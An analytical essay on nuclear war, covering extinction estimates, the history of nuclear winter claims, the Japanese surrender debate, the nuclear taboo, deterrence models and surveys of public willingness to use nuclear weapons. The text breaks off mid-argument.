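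Some low estimates can still be useful under their argument. They accept that independent arguments for safety reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one, and humanity has several possible protections, including farms in the Southern Hemisphere, remote islands and food that needs little sunlight.

These protections could justify putting the probability of extinction in a full-scale war well below 1%, perhaps at 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. They are not independent enough to justify one in billions, because the same years of cold and disrupted trade would weaken all of them at once, and an unknown effect of nuclear war might too.

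## What are the myths about nuclear weapons, and where did they come from?

Most researchers who have estimated the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone put it low, yet people often talk as if extinction were certain. That belief is part of nuclear mythology, meaning widely held beliefs about nuclear weapons that go beyond the evidence. The myths about destruction are that any nuclear war would kill everyone and that the arsenals could destroy the planet many times over. The myths about power are that the bomb wins wars, ends resistance and guarantees peace.

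A person can hold either belief without the other. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a nuclear war might end humanity, so he thought nobody could win one. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, believed it kept the peace but argued that its effects were less terrible than people feared. Winston Churchill combined the two in 1955, when he predicted that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". The political scientist John Mueller rejects both.

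### Doomsday before nuclear winter

The fear that a new weapon would end humanity is older than the nuclear bomb. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) collects predictions about poison gas from the years after the First World War. Gas had caused less than 1% of the war's battle deaths, and it had taken over a ton of gas, on average, to kill one person. Yet a former British War Ministry official told the House of Lords that 40 tons could kill everyone in London, and Sigmund Freud wrote that people could now easily "exterminate one another to the last man". These predictions show how badly people can misjudge a frightening weapon, but nuclear weapons are far more destructive than gas, as Mueller accepts.

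After 1945, some scientists deliberately stressed the worst outcomes. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said one of its aims was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first bombs, said three or four men with smuggled bombs could "blow up New York". Mueller estimates that one Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy about 1% of the city's area. The historian Paul Boyer, whom Mueller quotes, thinks the campaign backfired because frightened Americans came to rely on the bomb even more.

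Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), which became a film two years later, depicts human extinction. Its characters live in Melbourne and wait for fallout from a war in the Northern Hemisphere, fought partly with cobalt bombs, to drift south and kill them. Killing everyone this way would take far more radioactivity than any arsenal has been able to produce. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a US government booklet from the 1970s, dismissed the idea that fallout would end all life as far-fetched.

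Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) was more careful than its reputation suggests. Schell worried most about the loss of the ozone layer, and accepted that nobody could know whether a nuclear war would cause extinction. He argued that extinction would be so great a loss that people should treat the possibility of it as morally equal to a certainty. This makes the probability almost irrelevant, since the argument applies equally to a chance of one in a million and one in two. Readers could easily remember the conclusion and forget that Schell had called extinction only possible.

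The claim that the arsenals could destroy the world many times over usually comes from adding up yields. Sagan wrote in 1983 that the superpowers had over 50,000 weapons and 13,000 megatons, "enough to obliterate a million Hiroshimas". But the area a weapon destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its yield, so 13,000 megatons split equally among 50,000 weapons would destroy about 370,000 times the area destroyed at Hiroshima. Sagan also pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 or more people. He was arguing that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed for deterrence, which is different from being able to kill everyone several times.

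Television brought nuclear war to much larger audiences. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a drama about an attack on Kansas and Missouri, in November 1983. The BBC's *Threads* (1984) followed people in Sheffield through an attack and the thirteen years after it, during which a nuclear winter set in and Britain's population fell to a medieval level. Both films depict mass death and collapse rather than extinction, and the evidence supports those outcomes much better than the extinction in *On the Beach*.

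### How scientists launched nuclear winter

Sagan announced nuclear winter to the public about two months before the scientific papers appeared. On 30 October 1983 he published an article in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The next day, at a conference in Washington, he said he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

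Sagan and the other TTAPS scientists calculated that a war of 5,000 megatons would cool land away from the coasts to about −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons, exploded only over cities, would be almost as bad. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) put the threshold for a climatic disaster very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He argued that a large first strike would therefore be national suicide even if the victim never fired back, and that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the threshold. He also anticipated Parfit's argument about extinction, counting some 500 trillion future lives that extinction would prevent.

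The 100-megaton result relied on the extreme assumption that every warhead would burn a city centre with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about five to seven times the average for American cities. Large studies later in the 1980s found less severe cold, though Ross notes that they still predicted a major war would be catastrophic.

### How "cannot be excluded" changed

The warning that extinction "cannot be excluded" comes from *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, the biologists' companion to the TTAPS paper. The wording grew stronger as the claim reached the public:

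| Source | Human population | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' paper in *Science* | "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below" | "cannot be excluded" |
| Sagan in *Parade* | "would be reduced to prehistoric levels, or less" | "a real possibility" |
| Ralph Nader's newspaper column | Same as the biologists | "Suicide of the Species" (headline) |

The stronger version reached the public first, because *Parade* came out before *Science*. In *‘The Dark Nuclear Winter’*, the consumer advocate Nader also quoted the biologists as saying that the extinction of a large fraction of plants and animals "seems inevitable". The published version has "seems possible", though he may have used an earlier draft.

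Smithsonian magazine and Atomic Archive's page on nuclear winter later wrongly credited the sentence about extinction to the TTAPS climate study. The TTAPS scientists had warned only of "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". This mistake makes the biologists' judgement about survival look like the output of a climate model.

The biologists also mistakenly thought that almost any realistic war between the superpowers could cause extinctions at least as severe as those at the end of the dinosaurs' era, which was another reason they gave for not ruling out human extinction. Even the 150 Tg scenario is far milder than the effects of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

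### Sagan against Teller

Teller had once given a warning like Sagan's, writing in 1947 that it was "not even impossible to imagine" that an atomic war would endanger the survival of man. By 1983 he was the best-known scientist at Lawrence Livermore and was promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Sagan's conclusion about first strikes undercut much of the strategy that Teller supported.

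Teller called Sagan an "excellent propagandist" and nuclear winter "highly speculative", according to Big Think. As Ross describes it, Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties to know whether a war would cool the Earth, though he did not deny that it could. The two men debated before Congress in 1984. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan (1996) recalled that Teller had claimed both that the physics was wrong and that his own laboratory had discovered the effect years earlier. Sagan found no evidence of an earlier discovery, and said that keeping one secret would have been unforgivable.

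*National Review* called nuclear winter "a fraud", according to Skeptic, but the Pentagon took it seriously. A Defense Nuclear Agency briefing from February 1984 refers to "atmospheric trauma" from smoke; it is among the declassified documents reposted by the blog ohomen171 (2024). In 1985 the Defense Department publicly accepted that nuclear winter was possible but saw no need to rethink its strategy. Sagan told Congress that he would have given the department's study a D, or perhaps a C minus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.

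Teller was right about the uncertainty, since estimates of the soot still differ more than a hundredfold. But uncertainty was a poor reason to leave strategy unchanged, because the effects could also have been worse than Sagan thought. Sagan mistakenly presented the severe end of the range as what would happen.

### The opposite error

Governments have also understated what nuclear weapons do. In November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told senators that doctors considered radiation "a very pleasant way to die". In the early 1980s T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that Americans could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." Jones was right that earth protects people from fallout, but these shelters would not save people near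 the explosions or provide food afterwards.

American war planners made a less visible error. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden showed that they spent decades calculating blast damage but left out fire, although fire would often destroy a larger area. They thought fire was too unpredictable because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. Eden argues that this was partly habit, since the military had worked for years on predicting blast and had few fire experts. Planners who underestimate what each warhead destroys will think they need more warheads, so the error may have made the arsenals larger.

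The gap has not fully closed. Ross reports that the Defense Department's assessments have covered only the prompt effects that matter to military operations, such as blast and local fallout.

### Did the bomb make Japan surrender?

The belief in the bomb's power began with Japan's surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and attacked early the next morning, a few hours before the Americans bombed Nagasaki. Emperor Hirohito decided that night to accept defeat.

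In *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons*, a talk about his book of the same name, Ward Wilson argues that Japan surrendered because of the Soviet attack, not the bomb. The United States bombed 68 Japanese cities that summer. Among those attacks, Hiroshima ranks second in people killed, sixth in area destroyed and seventeenth in the share of the city destroyed. Japan's leaders had been losing a city every other day without giving in, so one more should not have changed their minds. The Soviet attack did change the military position, because Japan could not defend itself against two great powers attacking from two directions. In June, General Kawabe had called peace with the Soviet Union a fundamental condition for continuing the war.

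Wilson thinks both sides then had reasons to credit the bomb. Japan's leaders found it less embarrassing to lose to a miracle weapon than through their own mistakes, and Americans were glad to believe they had such a weapon. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa had already made a more detailed case for the Soviet role. He stressed that Japan had hoped Moscow would help it negotiate better terms, and the Soviet attack ended that hope.

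Sadao Asada and Richard Frank are among the historians who think the bomb mattered more than the Soviet attack. Asada points out that the emperor told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the new weapon meant the war had to end. Frank argues that Japan planned to make an American invasion so bloody that Washington would offer better terms. Prime Minister Suzuki said after the war that the bomb had undone this plan, because the Americans no longer needed to invade. If so, Wilson's rankings are beside the point, because the new threat was that one aircraft could destroy a city each time. Kawabe is also weak evidence for Wilson's view, because he wanted to fight on even after the Soviet attack.

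The emperor's statements support both explanations. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August he mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb", but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet attack and left out the bomb. Both shocks probably contributed to the surrender, and they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects confidently. Even if the bomb was decisive, Japan's surrender is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed country would respond, because Japan was already blockaded, its cities had been burned, it had no allies and it could not retaliate.

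Wilson argues that nuclear weapons are clumsy because they destroy whole cities, while most military targets are no bigger than a building. His claim that no war has ever been won by destroying a city goes too far. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht, although the Dutch were already losing.

### Mueller's case that the weapons hardly mattered

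Mueller accepts that an all-out attack with thousands of the largest weapons, or perhaps hundreds, could be as calamitous as the alarmists say, but he objects to people using the same language about a single bomb. He also argues that nuclear weapons were not needed to prevent a third world war. In his view, the victors of 1945 remembered the last war and were broadly content with what they had won, Soviet leaders preferred revolution and subversion to invasion, and both sides feared that any direct fight would escalate. He compares nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The first is more frightening, but people who want to live will avoid both.

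Soviet testimony partly supports him. Georgy Kornienko, who joined the foreign ministry in 1947, said that Moscow would never have started a major war even in a world without nuclear weapons, which he called an "additional factor".

The political scientist Robert Jervis answered an earlier version of this argument in 1988. Leaders who start a conventional war usually think they can win it, perhaps quickly and with tolerable losses, so they do not expect it to ruin them. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the winner could be destroyed too, and within hours. The memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second. Soviet leaders' later accounts of their intentions cannot settle the matter, because those leaders had faced American nuclear weapons for nearly all of the Cold War.

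In a later article on the Cato Institute website, Mueller argues that since none of the predicted disasters has happened, "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But the risk could have been serious and we could have avoided war with only ordinary luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be about 44%. The record refutes predictions like that of the novelist C. P. Snow, who said in 1960 that it was a "certainty" that bombs would go off within ten years, but it can't show that the danger was negligible.

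For the same reason, the long peace is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war. Wilson compares the argument to that of priests who throw someone into a volcano each year and take credit when it does not erupt.

### What the public believes now

Fear of extinction was widespread at the end of the tensest period of the Cold War. In a 1984 survey that Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble described in *Foreign Affairs*, 83% of Americans agreed that nobody could be certain life on Earth would continue after a nuclear war. This doesn't show that they expected extinction, since people who thought it unlikely could also reasonably agree.

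Awareness of nuclear winter now seems low. Ingram (2023) polled 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States for *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they had heard of it in recent media or culture. Slightly more people remembered it from the 1980s. People who were told about its likely effects were less willing to support nuclear retaliation.

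People can believe that nuclear war would end humanity without knowing how. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 2%, which is far from likely.

Americans' belief in the bomb's power seems no firmer. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Majority of Americans Want to Learn More about Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reports that in a 2023 poll with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, most Americans were unsure whether nuclear weapons would ultimately benefit or harm them personally.

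## Does fear of catastrophe hold leaders back from nuclear use?

William Perry, a former US defense secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine advising the president to strike first with nuclear weapons, because doing so "would likely bring about the end of civilization".

If fear of catastrophe restrains leaders, even an exaggerated fear could save lives, and correcting it might make nuclear use more likely. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, point out that the truth about nuclear winter affects deterrence only through what people believe about it. The risk from correcting an exaggeration depends on how much of leaders' restraint comes from fear of the very worst outcomes.

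### Cost and credibility

Deterrence works by making the other side expect an action to do it more harm than good. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) separates the cost of retaliation, meaning how much damage it would do, from its credibility, meaning how likely the other side thinks it is. Researchers often treat the two as one.

In a simple model, an attacker would gain *G* from an attack, would lose *C* if the victim retaliated, and thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*. The attacker holds back if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the chance of retaliation has to be above 10%. If the loss rises to 500, anything above 2% is enough. The basic argument that fear prevents nuclear use is that when the possible loss is catastrophic, even a threat the victim probably would not carry out can deter an attack.

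A larger loss from retaliation (*C*) can reduce the probability that the attacker assigns to retaliation (*p*). If retaliating would also cause famine in the victim's own country and in neutral ones, the attacker may doubt that the victim would retaliate. Suppose *p* starts at 20% and *C* at 100, so the expected loss is 20. If *C* rises to 500 and *p* falls to 10%, the expected loss rises to 50 and deterrence gets stronger. If *p* falls to 1% instead, the expected loss drops to 5 and the attack looks worthwhile. Greater destruction therefore weakens deterrence only if it reduces *p* by a larger factor than it increases *C*.

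The United States faced this problem in the 1950s. President Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" threatened a huge nuclear response to aggression. Critics said that in a crisis it would leave the country to choose between surrender and suicide, so opponents might not believe the threat. Strategists then developed plans for smaller strikes that a president might plausibly order. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such complicated calculations were unnecessary, because the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation would deter any attacker.

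The same disagreement now applies to accurate, low-yield weapons. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with ordinary long-range missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield weapons. Whether such weapons make nuclear use more likely depends on what has been holding leaders back:

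| Main restraint on leaders | Likely effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear war | Use becomes more likely, because it seems less destructive |
| Credibility of retaliation | Use becomes less likely, because threats are easier to believe |
| Nuclear taboo | Little change, because any nuclear weapon is unacceptable |
| Norm against killing civilians | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |

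If fear of destruction is the main restraint, small, precise nuclear weapons are dangerous because they make nuclear war look survivable. General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that precision could make the weapons more usable. But a leader who expects any nuclear use to escalate will find a small bomb nearly as frightening as a large one. President Kennedy told a meeting in December 1962 that nobody could prevent escalation once a country had resorted to nuclear weapons.

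### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot explain why leaders held back when nobody could retaliate. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, lists several such cases:

- The United States did not use nuclear weapons again in the years after 1945, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage.
- It did not use them in Vietnam, although it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.
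- It did not use a small one on Iraqi troops in the 1991 Gulf War, when few civilians would have died in the desert.
- Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War.
- The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

Tannenwald's explanation is the nuclear taboo, the norm that nobody should use nuclear weapons first, whatever their military value. She accepts that deterrence and luck also played a part, but argues that there might have been more nuclear use without the taboo. She points out that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them. China fought American troops in Korea, and Argentina invaded the Falklands. They may have expected the taboo to protect them.

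Realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, reply that leaders had practical reasons to hold back in all these cases. The United States could win the Gulf War, and Britain the Falklands War, with conventional weapons. Guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan offered few targets worth a nuclear bomb. A non-nuclear enemy may also have a nuclear-armed ally, and any use could encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons later. Holding back for that last reason is called self-deterrence, because it doesn't depend on a threat from the opponent. Realists can even accept that a taboo exists. As Tannenwald acknowledges in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, they could describe it as a sensible convention about weapons that are uniquely destructive and impossible to defend against.

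The history does not settle the argument. American officials openly discussed using nuclear weapons during the Korean War and the 1954 crisis over islands near Taiwan, but hardly at all by the time of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. A growing taboo would produce this change, but so would fear of retaliation, because the Soviet arsenal was also growing in those years. The decision not to use the bomb in Korea is better evidence for Tannenwald, who argues that worries about public reaction at home and abroad held Eisenhower back.

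Exaggerated fears may have contributed to the nuclear taboo. Tannenwald traces the taboo's growth partly to the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, and campaigners often warned that nuclear war would end humanity. But the taboo could outlast the belief that nuclear war would kill everyone. After the First World War, defenders of chemical weapons argued that gas killed fewer people than high explosives. Gas became taboo anyway, partly because people associated it with poison.

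### Self-assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction is the idea that each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, argue that nuclear winter would destroy the attacker even if the victim didn't retaliate, because smoke from a successful attack would spread around the world and ruin the attacker's harvests too. Carl Sagan had made the same argument in the 1980s.

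Without retaliation, a first strike would be suicidal only if it produced enough soot. Because it would aim to destroy the enemy's weapons, many of the warheads would explode over silos and bases, where there is little to burn. Researchers also dispute how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere. In Xia and colleagues' famine study, 16 Tg of soot cut the American food supply by only 1% but Russia's by 56%. An American first strike that produced 16 Tg would therefore be far from suicidal, though a Russian one might be.

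The argument is weakest for small wars. Robock and Toon say that after a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20% for four years, a serious loss for countries that had no part in the war. In a 2017 paper, Toon, Robock and others called being the aggressor in such a war "suicidal". Xia and colleagues' later simulation of that war does not support this, because the food supply in India and Pakistan falls by only about 1%.

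To be held back by the prospect of nuclear winter, a leader would also have to believe in it and fear it more than the consequences of not using nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks enemy missiles are about to launch, or who expects to lose both a war and their own life, may not worry much about crop failures a year later.

To hold leaders back, the prospect of nuclear winter would also have to add to their fear of retaliation. Scouras and colleagues report that many people think nuclear war is already so horrific that billions more deaths would hardly affect deterrence. They call this illogical, because it matters greatly whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions. Leaders may still think this way, however. If they do, persuading them that a nuclear war would kill several hundred million people, rather than everyone, would not make them much less restrained.

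Self-assured destruction would matter most to a leader who expected to escape retaliation. A leader might expect this when attacking an enemy without nuclear weapons, but such a war would probably involve too few warheads to cause a severe nuclear winter. The other main case is a large surprise attack that destroyed nearly all the enemy's weapons. Nuclear winter could deter that attack if the attack would also set many cities on fire and the leader knew this beforehand.

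### Did leaders act on nuclear winter?

Some American officials took nuclear winter seriously in private. In January 1985, J. J. Gertler of RAND wrote that it had serious implications for strategy and that it was "disturbing" to hear commentators suggest otherwise. He wanted the United States to avoid hitting cities and forests, move towards accurate, low-yield weapons, and persuade the Soviet Union to take nuclear winter seriously too. He also worried that fear of nuclear winter would make American threats less credible. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) describes his report and other documents from the period.

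Gertler's proposals would have reduced the soot from a war, but smaller and more accurate weapons might also have made starting one seem safer. Fear of catastrophe may lead people to try to make nuclear weapons less catastrophic instead of avoiding them.

The Defense Department did not change its policy. President Reagan's science adviser called the department's 1985 report to Congress "mostly mush", but a second report in 1986 reached the same conclusion and added that Reagan's planned missile defences would help, since fewer warheads would reach their targets. According to Malhotra and Jaworek, NATO stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war.

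Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins University defence research laboratory, conclude that nuclear winter has had "very little—if any" effect on American strategy. They also found no sign that any other nuclear state had changed its war plans because of it. They attribute the reductions in yields and arsenals to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War. War plans are secret, so outsiders could have missed some changes. But a government that wanted nuclear winter to deter its opponents would have reason to say publicly that it took the danger seriously.

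The best evidence on the other side comes from Reagan and Gorbachev. In a 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, Reagan mentioned scientists' warnings that a nuclear war could wipe out the Earth as we know it. Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ingram says there is strong evidence that the research influenced both men when they met in 1985 and 1986. But Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards, and he had other reasons to want arms control, including the cost of the arms race to a weak Soviet economy. The research probably reinforced both men's wish to reduce the danger rather than causing it.

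Most people in the debate seem to have used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that hawks cited it as a reason for limited nuclear options, modern weapons and missile defence, while doves cited it as a reason for arms control.

Scientists still complain that governments ignore the global effects of nuclear war. In a *Physics Today* article summarised in Zhao's *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War* (2026), Alan Robock, Lili Xia and their co-authors argue that military strategists dangerously underestimate these effects. If they are right, the prospect of self-assured destruction cannot be doing much to deter anyone now.

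### How willing is the public to use nuclear weapons?

Researchers cannot run experiments on real nuclear crises, so they ask people about imaginary ones. In 2013, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published one of the first large survey experiments of this kind. They gave a sample of Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. They varied the strikes' stated chances of success.

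Only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when both it and the conventional strike had a 90% chance of success, but about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%. A strong taboo should have prevented such a large shift. The main reason people gave for opposing nuclear use was also practical. They feared setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026, *Too brutal for war*).

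In 2017, Scott Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test. They described a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, at a cost of about 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or try to force a surrender by bombing an Iranian city. The size of the attack varied:

| Attack on the city | Americans who preferred it to invading |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | about 67% |
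| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | about 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | about 48% |

Nearly 60% said they would approve of the nuclear attack if the president ordered it, even if it killed 2 million people. People do seem to have a particular aversion to nuclear weapons, since support differs between the first two rows even though the number of deaths is the same, but the difference is only about 11 percentage points. Raising the number of deaths twentyfold reduced support by even less. According to Goddard and Larkin, later surveys found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel.

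Neither scenario gave people much reason to fear for themselves, because al-Qaeda and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The scenarios therefore tested the nuclear taboo and concern for foreign civilians, and provide little evidence about fear of catastrophe. Koch and Wells (2021) got different results by giving Americans vivid information about what nuclear weapons do. They found that both self-interest and moral concern could reduce support for using the weapons.

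Allison and colleagues tested a different scenario on 1,046 Americans in January 2023. Japan was fighting China and Russia, and the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. Each person saw ten pairs of possible strikes and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied four features:

- the target country, China or Russia
- the weapon, which could be nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber
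- the chance of success, 95% or 65%
- the number of deaths, described as "some", "many" or "a massive amount"

People chose the nuclear strike only 32.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they were neutral about the weapon. Even when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76% chose the alternative. The number of deaths influenced their choices most, but nuclear weapons were the least popular kind even when the strikes were described as equally deadly and equally likely to succeed.

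This looks like stronger evidence for a taboo than the earlier experiments, but there are other possible explanations. China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and people may have thought a nuclear strike was more likely to make them do so. People may also have taken "a massive amount" of deaths to mean a larger number when the weapon was nuclear. They also had several alternatives to compare, including cyberattacks, which most regard as nearly bloodless. Americans seem much less willing to use nuclear weapons when the enemy has them too and when the public can see other options.

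Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tested which arguments change people's minds by showing them arguments for and against nuclear use together, as in a real debate. Opposing arguments cancelled out most of the effects. The exception was the warning that American nuclear use could encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. Valentino's summary in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* does not include the size of the differences.

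Fear therefore does seem to restrain the public, but fear of a future attack on their own country restrains them most. People can worry about that without believing that nuclear war would cause extinction, or even nuclear winter.

### Does learning about nuclear winter reduce support for retaliation?

Ingram's 2023 poll of 3,000 people in Britain and the United States is the most direct test of whether nuclear winter matters to the public. Half first looked at two graphics about nuclear winter for one minute. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three 15-kiloton weapons over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Ingram then asked how strongly they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

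Ingram reported that support for a nuclear strike was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain among people who had seen the graphics. These are relative falls. The numbers of people in his summary give slightly different percentages, and show how small the change was:

| | Support without graphics | Support with graphics | Relative fall | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
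| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 17% | 3.6 |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 14% | 2.9 |

The report describes all its figures as statistically significant at the 95% level, but by a standard test these differences are not significant at that level in either country alone. If the graphics had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time in the United States and 15% of the time in Britain. For the two countries combined, the figure is about 2%, so the graphics probably had some effect.

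Ingram found larger falls among some groups of voters. Among Democrats, support for a nuclear strike was 15.8% with the graphics and 24.6% without them. Ingram does not mention that the whole American fall came from Democrats. Subtracting them from the American totals leaves 65 supporters with the graphics and 62 without. People may react to nuclear winter according to their politics, much as hawks and doves did in the 1980s, or the difference could be chance.

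It is also unclear whether nuclear winter caused the change. One of the graphics estimated both direct deaths from the explosions and deaths from famine, so people may have reacted to the direct deaths. A better experiment would show one group only the direct deaths and another group both. Ingram asked people how much various concerns, including global famine and escalation to all-out war, had influenced them, but he did not publish the answers.

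Most people opposed or were unsure about a nuclear strike even without the graphics, and large majorities preferred sanctions. The news reports also included an expert's warning that it would be very hard to keep a limited nuclear exchange from escalating. That warning may have already frightened readers so much that the graphics could add little to their fear.

### Do leaders follow the public?

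Public attitudes matter for nuclear use only if they affect the few people who decide. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, tested for this effect among members of the British Parliament and British and American government employees who work on policy. They described several nuclear crises and varied the stated level of public support for a nuclear strike.

High public support made these officials notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, and more likely to believe that their national leader would order a strike. Public opinion had less effect when the other side had already used nuclear weapons. Ingram's poll involved this kind of situation, so a fall of about three percentage points in public support for retaliation would probably change very little in government.

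A frightened public could restrain its leaders, but one that approved of bombing an Iranian city could encourage them. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) describes public support for nuclear use as alarmingly high and easy to change, and suggests that avoiding nuclear use may depend on restraint among elites. Logan thinks public opinion differs from elite opinion partly because most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. If so, a one-minute graphic should have less effect on a general or a president than on the people in Ingram's poll.

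Russvery support for using nuclear weapons against NATO had not risen, despite the government's threats, when Smetana and Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. An earlier survey found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which suggests an aversion to the weapons themselves. But Russian voters have much less influence over their president than British or American voters have over their leaders.

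Wargames come closer to showing how decision-makers might behave. Reid Pauly studied American games from 1958 to 1972 in which officials and other experts played national leaders in a crisis. Players worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. The games may understate fear because nobody's life was at risk, and players may have been more careful about their reputations because colleagues were watching.

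Public fear can also affect how foreign governments judge a country's nuclear threats. Smetana and colleagues found that officials took another country's threats much more seriously when they believed its public supported a strike. A public that dreads nuclear war may therefore restrain its own leaders but also make their threats to retaliate less credible.

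## Can exaggerated fear make nuclear use more likely?

A leader who thinks the other side dreads nuclear war may expect it to give in to a nuclear threat or a small nuclear strike. This is one of several ways exaggerated beliefs about nuclear weapons might lead someone to use them. No standard text sets out the whole argument, but parts of it appear in the work of people who agree about little else, including a Russian hawk, two American analysts who want their country to plan for limited nuclear war, and an Australian peace activist.

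The physicist and activist Brian Martin probably came closest to making the general claim that exaggerated fear makes nuclear use more likely. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), he argued that belief in extinction made people apathetic and left them unprepared for smaller nuclear wars. But he was criticising the peace movement's strategy, and did not claim that the belief made leaders more likely to attack.

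### A frightened opponent looks easy to coerce

In June 2023, the Russian foreign policy scholar Sergei Karaganov published an essay urging Russia to lower its threshold for nuclear use to frighten the West into abandoning Ukraine. He counted about two dozen steps Russia could take before a strike, such as warning people in countries that armed Ukraine to leave likely target areas. If the West still did not back down, Russia would have to "hit a bunch of targets in a number of countries". He thought only "a madman" would order American retaliation, because it would put Boston at risk for the sake of Poznan, Poland.

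Keay and Peters (2025) describe the same danger from the American side in *Learning to Love the Bomb?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They warn that Russia, China or North Korea might use a small nuclear weapon if it could not win a conventional war. Its leader might expect the United States to be too worried about escalation to respond, especially if the war was over an American ally.

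Such worry may be entirely reasonable, since a nuclear strike on a NATO country could lead to full-scale war. Exaggerated fear adds to the danger only if it makes people more willing to give in than the real risk justifies.

A small model, which none of these writers published, shows how this could change a leader's decision. Suppose a leader would gain *V* if the opponent yielded to a strike and lose *C* if it did not, and thinks the chance of yielding is *q*. If doing nothing brings neither gain nor loss, the strike looks worthwhile when:

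*q* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

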